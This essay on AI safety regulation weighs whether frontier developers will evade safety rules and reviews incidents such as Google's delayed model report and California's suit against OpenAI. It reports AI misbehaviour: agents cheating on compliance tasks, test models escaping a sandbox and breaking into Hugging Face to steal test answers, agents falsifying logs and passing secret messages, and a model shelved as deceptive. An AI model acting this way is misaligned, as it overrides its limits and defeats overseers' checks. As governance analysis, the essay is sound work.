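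An automated test can also become a precise rule for developers to game. Suppose the test wrongly clears 1% of dangerous models, and a developer can resubmit a model after making small changes. If the errors were independent, the developer would have a 63% chance of getting at least one of 100 versions cleared. The fees would total $1 million, which is little compared with the value of a frontier model. A regulator could prevent this by limiting attempts and keeping some test questions secret.

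The same problem could arise without dishonest intent. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes an "Inspector" program that checks whether an AI system complies with the law and a "Mechanic" program that alters the system until the Inspector finds nothing wrong. If the Inspector has a blind spot, the Mechanic's changes may hide a fault there instead of repairing it. Marino and Lane stress that wrongly passing a system is an especially serious error. They also want the information the Inspector receives to be complete, current and verifiable, but they describe verification without direct access to the data or model as an open problem.

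AI agents that do compliance work may also cut corners. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), by the security startup Gray Swan, measured how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An agent that cheats on a compliance task might report a safety test it never ran, so box-ticking could occur without any person deciding to do it. Rates in real compliance work could be higher or lower, but the large differences between models suggest that regulators should care which one a company uses. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that automated 10,000 checks a year could expect about 80 to be unreliable.

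O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved compliance system might be inspected less often or presumed to have complied. They would deny this protection to a company that misled or manipulated the system. To enforce that condition, a regulator would still have to inspect companies occasionally to check the system's reports.

Automation could remove one cause of the American inspectors' inconsistency, since software can check every one of a thousand rules. It would do less to prevent paper compliance, because an AI agent can produce convincing records faster than any nursing-home administrator. The American inspectors found medication errors by watching nurses give out medicines. The equivalent for a frontier model is direct testing by the regulator or by an evaluator the developer does not control.

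## Whether AI developers are in the position of clinicians and researchers

Most of the detailed evidence on workarounds comes from nurses, doctors and researchers. Applying it to AI takes an argument by analogy:

1. Clinicians and researchers often go around a burdensome rule when they are short of time, other people bear most of the harm, nobody is likely to notice and they cannot get the rule changed.
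2. Frontier developers would face the same conditions under detailed safety rules.
3. Frontier developers will therefore often go around those rules.

The first premise has reasonable support, although "often" should not be read as "usually", since most of the nurses in Tucker's pharmacy experiment followed policy. The second premise is harder to assess because "developer" can mean a company worth more than a trillion dollars or one of its engineers trying to finish a test by a deadline.

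### The company and its employees

A nurse who scans a spare barcode usually decides alone, during a shift, and breaks her employer's policy. An AI company's workaround may take executives and lawyers months to plan, and the employees who carry it out may not break any rule.

Suppose a law requires developers to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. A company could describe a large improvement as an update to an old model and release it without the tests, which would be avoision. An engineer at a company that intends to obey the law could engage in box-ticking by running the tests on an unfinished version and recording the results as if they came from the final model, and the executives might never find out.

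The burden view predicts that quicker tests would reduce both kinds of conduct. Its claim about unfair treatment fits the engineer, or a founder who resents the regulator, better than it fits a legal department. On the deterrence view, the company weighs the fine against the value of releasing earlier. The engineer does not pay the fine, so she may worry more about missing the deadline. On the misfit view, the engineer skips a test because she thinks it no longer measures anything, perhaps because the model can detect when it is being tested. A company with the same objection could raise it with the regulator, so if it skipped the test secretly, that would be evidence against this explanation.

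An AI company's employees may also share in the gains from a breach, whereas a nurse who skips a scan might save half a minute. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research suggesting that groups act more dishonestly when their members share a reward, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. At that valuation, an employee with 0.001% of the company would own $15 million in shares, and would lose $150,000 if a delayed release lowered the share price by 1%.

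### Time pressure and competition

Unlike a nurse, who can't put off a patient's medicine until next month, an AI company chooses its own release dates. Its time pressure comes largely from rivals and investors. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

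Competition makes AI companies more like the New York garages that passed polluting cars to keep their customers than like nurses, who don't lose patients to a faster colleague. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Even if two companies would both prefer that both slow down, neither will slow down if each does better by continuing at full speed whatever the other does.

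A law that binds both companies could give them the outcome they prefer, so executives who worry about market share can sincerely support it. But once the law is in force, competition also gives each company a reason to evade it, because a company that secretly skips a test gets ahead of a rival that runs it. A company has less to fear from complying if it expects the regulator to catch rivals that skip tests. Nurses have no similar interest in enforcement, since a nurse gains little when colleagues on another ward follow the barcode policy.

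Some rivals are not subject to the law. American companies fear that Chinese developers would overtake them during a slowdown, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* argues that an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese companies too, because they often copy the capabilities of American models. Even if that is right, American companies may still act on their fear of being overtaken.

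### Who suffers and who would notice

When a nurse draws up the wrong dose, the patient suffers. Similarly, a developer puts strangers at risk if it skips a test of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons. But if people lost control of an AI system, the developer's own staff could die along with everyone else. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

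That gives employees some selfish reason to follow safety rules, but one company's compliance removes only part of the risk. Suppose the risk is 10% and five companies each contribute two percentage points. A company that removed its whole share would still leave its staff with an 8% risk, and would bear the full burden of the delay. The more a company expects others to build the same systems anyway, the less its own compliance protects its staff.

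Developers also get less feedback from rare harms than hospitals do. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. If each launch carried a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of no disaster in all 12 would be 89%. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of safety, as it is for a nurse who skips identity checks.

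A regulator knows a developer's tests mainly through the developer's own reports, much as an ethics board knows a study through the researcher's description. But many people inside the company would know if it skipped a whole round of testing. Some are organising through the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", The Irish Times reports. Others may keep quiet because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* recommends anonymous reporting, private interviews with outside reviewers and a clear explanation of what those agreements allow, though none of this would catch an engineer who alters a log that only she reads.

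How easily a breach can be detected also depends on what the rule forbids. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could enforce an international halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Testing an idea at full scale takes a lot of computing power, which makes it easier to detect. But Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight advanced Nvidia chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

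### A few companies with many lawyers

A regulator could put an inspector inside every frontier AI developer, whereas no health department could put one beside every nurse. Scher points out that America's nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. *To slow down or not?*, in The Straits Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an independent evaluator inside each frontier company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea.

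Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers could be relevant to frontier development, so the small number of companies helps regulators less with monitoring individuals. Having so few companies also makes a bad rule harder to recognise. A regulator can compare many hospitals, but three AI companies that make the same complaint may just share a commercial interest.

A company can hire people whose only job is compliance, whereas a nurse has to comply with rules while doing her other work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complex certification process, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), while start-ups would find it much harder. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2* reports that in July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, rejected any system that required "a team of lawyers before you can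 get a model out". For the largest developers, the lawyers would probably cost far less than a long delay. But lawyers who can prepare a safety filing can also look for a reading of the law that exempts the company from filing, so a large legal department makes both compliance and avoision easier.

Companies are also much better placed than nurses to change the rules. In 2025 Silicon Valley executives and investors committed more than $100 million to a pro-AI campaign group, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Developers covered by California's SB 53 can rewrite their own safety frameworks, so few breaches could mean either that the frameworks work or that the companies have weakened them.

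### Whether developers believe in the rules

In 2023, at least, experts at the leading AI companies told researchers that they supported safety practices, although Sotala and Yampolskiy had feared that developers would regard AI regulation as a nuisance and the danger as exaggerated. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts in companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed that companies trying to build AGI should assess a model's risks before deploying it. The same share supported tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models. Company staff's average score across 50 proposed practices was 1.54 on a scale from –2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics.

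The survey probably overstates support among developers in general. The researchers selected people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so the company staff who replied may have been more worried than their colleagues. The researchers also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, since people can support "risk assessment" without agreeing on how long it should take. Some of the more intrusive practices were less popular. 16.2% opposed avoiding sudden jumps in capability, 15.4% opposed letting other companies scrutinise a lab's work, and 13.7% opposed treating updates like new models, the requirement that the company in the earlier example wanted to escape.

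Nobody appears to have since surveyed a representative sample of company staff on such questions. The nearest substitute is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing development. The signatures don't show what other employees think. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also notes that the signatories wanted these tools to be ready for later use and did not call for an immediate slowdown. An employee could support building such tools and still resent current compliance paperwork.

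The resignations of autumn 2026 suggest that believing AI is dangerous does not make a company careful. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said that neither company was acting responsibly even though AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". According to the Center for AI Safety, Coxon's explanation was that developers either had not absorbed the risk or felt locked in a race with less responsible rivals. People who resign in protest are not typical employees, but Hubinger, who stayed, agreed with Coxon that developers hold this belief.

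This makes developers more like clinicians, since nurses who skip a barcode scan generally believe in patient safety too. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals may even cite the danger as a reason to avoid a rule, arguing that a delay would harm the public by giving those rivals the lead. The nurse who left her computer outside an infectious patient's room reasoned similarly. But she had little to gain, while the company would gain customers and investors, so outsiders have less reason to trust its judgement.

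Robinson thinks that rules and laws are not enough and that the culture of the companies has to change. In 3½ years at OpenAI, he knew of no colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees about culture and argues that people determined to game a rule will always manage to. That may be true of a company with a legal strategy, but it is less true of an engineer in a hurry, since many people who take shortcuts under pressure will follow a rule if it is easy enough.

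### Ethics boards for AI research

If developers resemble medical researchers, governments or companies might set up review boards modeled on medicine's ethics boards. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed proposals for AGI review boards in 2015, and two respondents to the 2023 survey suggested that companies set up internal ones. American ethics boards do not fill this role, because under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying research findings.

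Stanford University has tried a different kind of board, the Ethics and Society Review, which examines proposals for AI research grants (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). Applicants write a page or more about how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. At least two academics from different fields comment, and the applicants receive no money until the review is complete. In its first year, the panel considered six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked applicants to respond to its concerns about all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project.

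The researchers mostly liked the review. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. However, among those whom the panel had not asked for a response, 37% would go through it again only if the university required it. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change to their project. One engineer said the team might reorganise its whole study of buildings and well-being around privacy.

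The interviews give some support to Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's emphasis on fair treatment. The panel asked one earth scientist how the team would share its findings on sea level with nearby Indigenous communities. The scientist replied that living near an ice sheet did not make those communities more affected, and the panel accepted the answer. The scientist was grateful to deal with "a responsive person" instead of a form that required an answer regardless. But courtesy would not have made a long process acceptable, because nearly all the interviewees said they would not have had time for a more burdensome one.

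Some early applicants named a risk and argued it was unlikely, which satisfied the request for a statement but did nothing about the risk. The organisers responded by requiring a plan to reduce each risk. The survey did not measure whether researchers kept to their plans. Some researchers had also applied because they liked the idea of the review, so their approval is weak evidence of how reluctant researchers would react.

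The board's power comes from the grant. A researcher who disliked the review could look for money elsewhere, and a frontier company does not need the grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a review to other resources, such as permission to hire. A frontier developer could tie it to computing time, which its researchers cannot easily get elsewhere. But the executives who control the computing time could overrule the board, whereas university officials are not allowed to approve a study that an ethics board has rejected.

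Scher considers a system, backed by government authority, in which AI companies would have to register their plans for sensitive research in advance during an international halt. Software could screen the plans much faster than an ethics board does. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental breaches and to leave deliberate offenders with fewer excuses. It is one of 28 measures in the paper, and for known companies Scher prefers automated checks of their code and how they use their AI models.

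The history of ethics boards supports that preference. A registered plan is the researcher's own account of the work, and the researcher can make it dull, vague or false. It is harder to mislead a reviewer with code, because the code determines what the experiment does. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

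### Where the analogy holds

The medical evidence applies best to individual employees. An engineer with a deadline, a tedious test and a log that nobody checks is in much the same position as a nurse who works far from the pharmacy. Tucker's experiment gives some reason to expect that a quicker test would prevent some of the engineer's shortcuts, although the engineer may have far more money at stake than a nurse.

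The analogy probably exaggerates the danger that companies will secretly evade the rules. A regulator can watch a handful of developers closely, the largest can afford to comply, and a cover-up would require employees who fear the technology to stay silent. Scher describes established developers as generally law-abiding and guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level. However, Scher calls that figure speculative, and most current safety laws carry fines rather than prison terms.

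The analogy with clinicians also understates the danger of avoision and of weak rules. A developer can hire lawyers to argue that its model falls outside a rule's legal definitions, or pay for a campaign to change the rule, while a nurse has no comparable options. Companies that plan around tax law are a better guide to what a developer might do. The analogy also understates how serious the consequences of a shortcut can be. A medication error usually harms one patient, and the hospital can change its procedure before the next patient arrives, but a developer whose model causes a catastrophe may not get the chance to correct its procedures.

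## What AI developers have done under safety obligations so far

The public record of how AI developers behave under safety obligations contains only about a dozen episodes since 2024, most involving OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In most of these, the company either argued that an obligation did not apply or openly changed it. None is a proven case of secret evasion, although California has accused OpenAI of misleading the public. Successful evasion leaves little trace, so these episodes are better evidence of how companies interpret rules than of how often they break them.

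### Models released without a safety report

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety test results. The promise was voluntary and covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's existing ones. Google and other companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, apparently breaking both sets of promises, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google advertised the model as its most capable yet, so it could hardly claim that the model was too weak for the promises to apply. It relied instead on the model's stage of development. According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage.

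About three weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page summary, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card's safety information "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". That August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI institute, had checked the model (Fortune, 2025).

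Google's defence depends on a label that Google controls. In a footnote to a later version of the card, Google explained that it had renamed the March model from "Preview" to "Experimental" to distinguish it from an updated version. That is a reasonable way to avoid confusion, but it also means Google could change a model's stated stage after people had begun using it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson explained that the model "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI said GPT-4.1 outperformed some of the company's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming, but a model can do that without being more powerful overall than the best models available.

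The GPT-4.1 case looks like avoidance, and fairly harmless if the model added no new danger. The Gemini case is closer to a breach. Google broke its promise if it had committed to informing people when they start using a model, because the report came weeks later. If the promise set no deadline, the delay was avoision.

The burden view explains the delay poorly, since Google said that it had already tested the model rigorously, and a six-page summary is little work for a company of its size. The deterrence view explains it better, because Google was competing to release models quickly and faced no fine for breaking a voluntary promise. The misfit view also has some support, because a full report on a model that the developer is still changing may soon be out of date. However, that is a better argument for publishing a short report at launch than for publishing none.

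### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

California's SB 53 made this kind of promise a legal duty for large developers in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and has officials check them. The paper says California still has to make several choices, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. A dispute a month after the law took effect showed why the level of detail matters.

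OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities once the model reached a "high" level of cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing the model without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports the arguments on both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

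OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. The company interpreted it as requiring the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in testing.

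Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The company had written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition.

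Whether the release was a breach depends on whether the critics or OpenAI are right about the wording. The clarification resembles an open change to the framework, but OpenAI presented it as what the framework had always meant. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

SB 53 lets developers rewrite their frameworks, so OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy before the release with almost no effort. The burden of changing the framework therefore cannot explain this episode. Adding the safeguards might have been much more burdensome, and the company was trying to regain its lead in AI programming. This favours the deterrence view, but a drafting mistake would have produced the same dispute. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would gain less from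 vague wording.

### Lapses and weaker promises

Anthropic has reported breaches of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, the company disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its tests. It also said that standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, might have slightly improved performance on some evaluations. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

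The late evaluations resemble a researcher filing a form late. The weak tests matter more, because a developer that does not get a model's best performance can underestimate how dangerous it is, and an official who sees only the score will not notice. Anthropic published the lapses, so they were breaches but not evasion. But admitting minor faults under a voluntary policy does a company little harm and may even improve its reputation, so the disclosure is weak evidence of how Anthropic would handle a serious breach that carried a fine.

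A developer can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

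A company that changes its rules openly, as in these cases, has nothing to hide. Anthropic argued that following the old rule could defeat the rule's purpose, which is a version of the misfit view. Its new policy also promised regular public reports on its models' risks, which a company seeking only to escape oversight would have had little reason to add. But the same change let Anthropic keep pace with its rivals, as the deterrence view would predict. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, and the company's own staff may not be able to either.

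### The attack that California's law did not cover

The most serious episode so far began in July 2026 with a safety test in which OpenAI measured how well two of its models, one unreleased, could hack. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to outside software libraries, and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to the state's later complaint, about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days.

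SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it was doubtful whether this incident qualified. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the law recognises four kinds of incident and that three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and an incident must meet every part of the definition. The table sets out the arguments and includes facts that emerged after Arnold and Llerena wrote.

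| Part of the definition | Reason to think it applied | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents falsified parts of their activity logs | The models may just have used every available means to finish the task |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | The test measured hacking inside the sandbox, not escape from it | The models were taking a hacking test with their safety filters off |
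| It demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Unreleased AI had attacked another company without human direction | Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited |

On 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The evidence that agents had falsified their logs came later that month, in a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. This evidence strengthens the case that the first part of the definition was met but adds little to the case for the third, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy.

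OpenAI did not arrange its test to escape the reporting rule, so this was neither evasion nor avoidance. The rule still fitted the work badly. The misfit view usually concerns rules that require something useless or harmful, but this rule required too little. Developers had to report an incident only once they knew how serious it was, and officials wanted the reports partly to find that out.

Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a company must report only what a risk assessment reveals, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to look less hard for risks. They propose covering more incidents while making each report less burdensome, for instance by letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Companies could also send a brief notice first and add details after dealing with the emergency.

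### What the companies disclosed anyway

On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the attack, although it arguably had no duty to. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during security tests, after a mistake left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Meta disclosed a similar breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these incidents triggered California's law.

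These disclosures are evidence that companies sometimes reveal more than the law requires. The evidence is weaker in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it five days earlier. OpenAI might have expected investigators to trace the attack eventually.

Voluntary disclosure also lets a company choose what to leave out. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been too minor to interest anyone outside the company.

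OpenAI limited the outside investigation too. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report still revealed a good deal, including the secret messages that agents left for one another, but it could not establish whether OpenAI had ignored a warning, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

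Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said of SB 53 at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, the law doesn't require an outside auditor. An absence of incident reports could mean that companies are hiding incidents or that nothing has met the law's definition of an incident.

### California goes to court

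California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its safety practices.

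OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But Bonta's office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

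Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. His explanation is close to the deterrence view, but it is a prosecutor's claim about motive, and the court has not yet heard the evidence.

The suit's two claims rest on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. A single violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

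A penalty of $400,000 would hardly affect a frontier developer's decisions. But a court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. On the deterrence view, those orders matter far more than the fine. They could also make other developers more careful about what they promise, or more reluctant to publish promises that a prosecutor might later call deceptive.

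### Europe's code and first inquiries

Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but the AI Act still binds it, so the refusal was neither evasion nor avoidance. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta could have less work outside the Code if its own method of complying is simpler, or more if officials keep asking it to explain that method.

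Elon Musk's AI company accepted the safety chapter, which critics of the Code consider the most burdensome, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. If paperwork were its main concern, it would probably have done the opposite. The company called the copyright chapter an overreach, so it may have worried more about lawsuits and its use of training data than about compliance work. Musk has also warned about the dangers of AI for years, and his company may agree with more of the safety chapter.

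The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The Commission did not name the recipients, but a senior official reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

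The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish had applied to new models for a year. Some of these companies may not have been late, because the Act gives providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. A request for information is an early step and does not establish a breach.

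A summary of training data is a small task compared with a programme of safety tests, so if many of the companies ignored the duty to publish one, the burden probably wasn't the reason. They did stand to gain by not publishing, because copyright holders could use a summary to work out whom to sue, and the Commission could not fine the companies for the first year. If the deterrence view is right, many will publish now that the Commission can fine them.

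That depends on whether companies expect the Commission to use its powers. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that corrective orders would probably outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

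### A light rule that few employers visibly followed

A New York City law on hiring software provides a better test of whether people work around a rule only when it is a heavy burden. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check each tool for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers employers of every kind, so it provides little direct evidence about frontier developers, but researchers have counted how many employers appear to comply.

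In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices from 13.

The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer could argue that a manager makes the real decision and that the software's score is only one consideration. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". A missing audit may mean that a company broke the law, practised avoision or had nothing to audit.

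A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city was doing little to tell these apart. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. If all 17 were real breaches, the department had missed about 94% of them.

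The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Applicants cannot easily complain about software they do not know an employer is using. In the deterrence model, ignoring even a rule that costs little to follow is worthwhile when detection is unlikely and the penalty is small.

Local Law 144 is less burdensome than the AI Act's safety rules, but an audit still costs money, and an employer that publishes evidence of bias could face a discrimination suit. The law therefore does not show that burden has no effect on compliance. It does suggest that lightening a rule will not secure compliance if nobody checks, and that employers will often decide a rule doesn't apply to them if the decision is left to them.

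### Delays that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI has also slowed its own work for safety when no regulator had ordered it to. In August 2026 the company said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security in place. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

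A month later the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

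OpenAI gave up a release date in a highly competitive market when it could have relaxed its standard or interpreted it generously, as critics say it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. This is the best evidence against a simple version of the burden view, on which a burdensome safety rule should produce a workaround.

The deterrence view can still explain the GPT-6.1 decision. After the Hugging Face attack, another incident would have harmed OpenAI's reputation and strengthened any case against it, and California had already announced its investigation. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. The company's leaders may simply have been worried about the danger. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex before the attack and made the GPT-6.1 decision after it, as one would expect if the attack had raised either the expected penalty or the company's concern.

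OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find compliance harder to afford. OpenAI itself had warned a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage companies often could not. Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

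OpenAI already pays for such safeguards, so it would gain from a law that made its rivals pay too. Its request therefore does not show how it would respond to a duty it had not proposed. The delays to Astra do not show this either, because OpenAI was applying its own standards and could decide for itself when a model had met them.
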